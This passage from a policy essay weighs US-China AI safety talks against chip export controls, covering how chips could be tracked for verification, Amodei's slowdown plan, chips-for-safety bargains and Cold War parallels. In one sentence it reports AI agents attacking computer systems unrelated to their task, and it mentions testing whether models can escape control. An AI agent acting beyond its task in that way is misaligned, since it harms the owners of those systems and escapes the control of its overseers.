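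An emergency warning doesn't have this advantage, because Chinese officials may be unable to check it in time. The objection is therefore strongest against the incident channel, the part of the dialogue that both governments have formally agreed to create.

Using chips as the test of American sincerity also suits Beijing, which wants the chips anyway. An American could just as well propose rare earth licences as the test of Chinese sincerity. The Fudan researchers write that communication matters even more when the conditions for broad cooperation are missing, and they do not conclude that the talks should wait. Their view is close to what supporters of separation believe.

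### Does Beijing gain too much from talking?

American critics worry less about trust than about what Washington might concede. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Harding (2026) argued that the September summit should be judged by whether China carried out its earlier promises. He had reason to be wary, since Chinese soybean purchases had picked up only in the preceding weeks and an agreement to buy Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart. He urged Trump to reject any agreement that weakened controls on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and advised officials to be sceptical of AI guardrails that nobody could verify or enforce.

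Most of this is an argument against trading chips for promises. A supporter of separation could agree with nearly all of it, because American negotiators cannot concede chips if the talks exclude them. Harding's doubt about unverifiable guardrails is a better argument against the current talks. It applies fully to the understanding on humans in military decisions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, but it matters less for an alert, which can be useful even if no treaty enforces it.

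Others fear that Beijing would use the talks to collect information, and that even an equal exchange could have unequal results. For example, if each side shared its five best safety tests and the American ones were better, China would learn more. American officials believe they are ahead, so they expect to lose from most equal exchanges.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 dealt with a similar problem by setting in advance what each side could see. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. An AI equivalent might be an incident form with a fixed list of questions, so that neither government would have to decide during an emergency how much to reveal. A determined intelligence service could still learn something from the meetings,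 but it also has other ways to find out, and American officials would be learning about China too.

### Checking limits on training means finding the chips

The objection that AI risk and chips are one subject is harder to answer. If the two governments went beyond warnings and agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size, each would have to check that the other wasn't doing so secretly. Training at that scale takes thousands of chips, so inspectors would need to know where the chips were.

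*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying such agreements. Seven include a register of where AI chips are, and three include export controls on the chips. An agreement could therefore work without export controls, but it would probably need data on where the chips are.

They divide the work into three tasks: monitoring the chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. Monitoring declared chips is the easiest in principle, since inspectors can cut the power if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

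The checks would fail first at finding hidden chips. Epoch AI, a research group, could link only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular sites, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

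Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on similar hardware, so on 10,000 chips the job would take:

2,788,000 ÷ 10,000 = 279 hours, or just under twelve days.

A site slightly too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore have trained one of the best Chinese models of 2024 in less than two weeks. It would still be about thirteen times larger than the largest H200 cluster that the November remote-access rule leaves uncontrolled. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, inspectors will have to look for smaller buildings.

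Such an agreement and the export controls would interfere with each other. Members would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, which amounts to an export control with China among the members. China would also have to declare the chips it already has, including any smuggled ones. A Chinese company that did so honestly would be giving BIS evidence against its suppliers. The agreement would therefore need an amnesty or a promise to keep the declarations from BIS, and Congress might not accept either.

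American controls also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, and each one that succeeds is another site to inspect. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments keep the supply chain concentrated so that monitoring stays possible. Controls on chipmaking machines help keep it concentrated for now by slowing the Chinese factories down.

Tracking devices inside the chips would cause a similar difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a chip could report its rough location without foreign inspectors entering the building. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the same kind of device would help the United States enforce its current export controls, even if other countries didn't trust it. An agreement would work better if they trusted the device, so Beijing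 would probably want one that its own engineers had helped design.

The official dialogue has not taken up limits on training, so none of this affects it yet. The two governments can define an incident, set up a phone line and discuss testing without anyone having to count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes similar modest steps before a formal treaty, such as secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The governments can therefore keep AI risk separate from export controls in the early steps, but this becomes harder as they try to limit what laboratories build.

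### Slowing down while keeping a lead

Some Americans who want AI development to slow down regard the chip controls as part of the safety plan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, traces them partly to "compute governance", the theory that governments can steer AI by controlling the computing power it needs. Tarun Chhabra led the American delegation at the Geneva talks in 2024 and later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

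Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the fullest version of this view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work can't keep pace. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He proposes three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each leading company.
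- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But if American laboratories take an extra year and Chinese laboratories do not, the American lead shrinks by a year. The Fudan researchers quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that the best Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". A lead of months is too short to allow a delay of a year or two, so either China has to slow down as well or the American lead has to grow.

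Amodei supports both export controls and coordination with China on AI safety. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he used his September essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He believes these measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he restated the third step of his plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for setting up the incident channel. He had told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting the controls "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a contest between two equally matched countries.

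Amodei's position is a form of separation, since he wants to discuss safety with China without offering chips in return. But the slowdown depends on the export controls. He thinks the US lead allows for caution, and the US would lose that lead if Washington relaxed the controls to improve relations.

Chinese officials and commentators rejected the September essay within two days. The foreign ministry called it fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), and an editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) argues the case more fully. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, says Amodei contradicts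 himself by admitting that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation while proposing restrictions to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has taken part in the talks with Brookings from the start, says Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest, and readers should allow for it, but this doesn't make the argument about lead time wrong. Xiang's charge of contradiction is not quite right, because governments often put pressure on a rival while negotiating with it. But he does identify the plan's weakness, which is that China would have to slow down under an arrangement whose American supporters openly hope to keep it behind. A separate Fudan University commentary notes that Anthropic itself had described any pause as something laboratories in several countries would have to undertake "under the same conditions". Those conditions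 would be hard to offer while also widening the American lead.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a more personal answer from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer. Liu regards the race as destructive and says he takes part only because other companies would carry on without him. But he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to control the most advanced AI, and wants it to be open and cheap for everyone. Despite his worries about the race, he doesn't welcome a slowdown, because he fears concentrated power more.

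Some people outside China also criticise the approach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that when every side places enormous value on being first, safety research gets less time and money, secrecy grows and cooperation between the United States and China becomes harder. The American blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei on export controls but thinks describing China in such adversarial terms makes a good outcome less likely.

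In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute Beijing's position to geopolitics and suggest that it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China might then accept a slowdown without getting anything in return. Until then, anyone who wants Chinese laboratories to slow down has to say what China would gain.

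### Chips in exchange for safety commitments

One option is to link the two issues by offering access to chips in return for safety commitments, which would reverse the American policy of 2023. The closest published proposal is the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons may share in civilian nuclear technology. Countries outside the chip agreement would have restricted access to the most advanced chips, giving them a reason to join.

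In one possible bargain with Beijing, the United States would license an agreed number of chips to Chinese laboratories each year. In return, the laboratories would report serious incidents, test their models for agreed dangers and let inspectors confirm the size of their training runs. If they stopped cooperating, the United States would withhold the next year's chips.

This might work because it offers Beijing something concrete, which neither the present dialogue nor Amodei's plan does. Yearly deliveries would also give China a reason to keep its promises after signing. The sales could make verification easier, since imported chips in known data centres are easier to monitor than smuggled chips or Chinese-made ones. And both governments showed in 2025 that they are willing to relax controls in exchange for concessions.

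The main objection to selling China chips in return for AI safety promises is that it could undermine Washington's stated reasons for the controls. BIS says China uses advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and to guide military decisions. A promise to test chatbots would not address either use, and selling the chips anyway would suggest that the danger was never so serious. Allies that joined the controls because Washington persuaded them on security grounds might question why they had given up sales.

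Whether Washington could accept AI safety commitments in exchange for chip sales depends on why it restricts the chips. If it objects to China having the computing power at all, no safety commitment can make a sale acceptable. If it objects to military use and imposes general restrictions because it can't tell military users from civilian ones, a reliable way to check how the chips are used would remove much of the objection. BIS gave the second reason in 2022, when it pointed to military-civil fusion, but its later rules also treat the building of advanced models in China as a threat. A bargain could satisfy the objection to military use only if the checks worked, and Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as "nascent".

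Another problem is that China could stop sending incident reports in a day, while the United States could not take back 100,000 chips already delivered. Smaller deliveries or chips that stop working without a renewed licence would limit the loss. But Chinese regulators, who summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, would probably object to chips that Washington could switch off.

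It is also uncertain whether Beijing would concede much in return for American chips. It has held back many of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell, and the Fudan researchers say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. They put Chinese companies' share of AI chip shipments in China at more than 41% in 2025. American chips become less useful as an inducement as that share grows, which gives supporters of the bargain a reason to seek it soon.

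Linkage would also give Beijing a reason to withhold safety measures that benefit China itself. A Chinese laboratory that tests whether its models can escape control protects its own country first. If Washington offers to loosen export controls in return for these tests, Chinese officials have a reason to delay them until it offers more, and to cancel them in the next dispute over chips. Linkage therefore suits demanding commitments that Beijing would not otherwise make, such as inspections and limits on training. Using it for an emergency line would put at risk something that both sides already say they want.

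### The Cold War comparison

People who argue that talks can survive alongside export controls usually cite the Cold War, when the West restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) uses this kind of history to argue that dialogue can coexist with rivalry. From 1949 until 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee in Paris, known as CoCom, to agree on which goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, including computers.

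Some Cold War episodes closely resemble recent ones. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let an American company, Control Data, sell one of the world's fastest computers to a Soviet weather institute, because weapons designers might have used it. The two countries kept negotiating the SALT II treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, and their leaders signed it in 1979. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees, much as BIS now claims authority over chips made abroad. Eleven days later, new talks on long-range nuclear weapons opened in Geneva.

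Other disputes did disrupt US-Soviet arms control. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the vote never took place. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles because new American missiles were arriving in West Germany, though Moscow had put up with decades of restrictions on technology. Beijing behaved similarly in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan but responded to chip controls with controls on minerals.

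While CoCom was in force, American and Soviet scientists worked together on verification, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this helped advance the arms control agreements. It is a good precedent for joint research on AI verification, and the test sites were far more secret than most data centres.

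The comparison is weaker for limits on what laboratories may build. The arms treaties limited missiles, which neither country bought from the other. Moscow could accept a ceiling on launchers without raising the subject of computers, while Washington kept refusing to sell them. A limit on AI training would limit the use of the same chips that the United States refuses to sell to China. The first arms treaties also needed no inspectors, because American satellites could count missile silos. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or recommending videos.

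The balance of power was different too. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, their arsenals were roughly equal, and both governments could see an advantage in stopping there. American officials now say the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. A limit that preserved that lead would require a bigger concession from Beijing than Moscow made in the missile treaties.

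Moscow also had little trade with the United States to withhold. China can close American car factories by delaying export licences, so an American president has a stronger reason to bargain over technology controls than any president had during the Cold War. Governments owned the missiles and could promise to dismantle them, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. The US government would first have to gain the power to make those companies comply.
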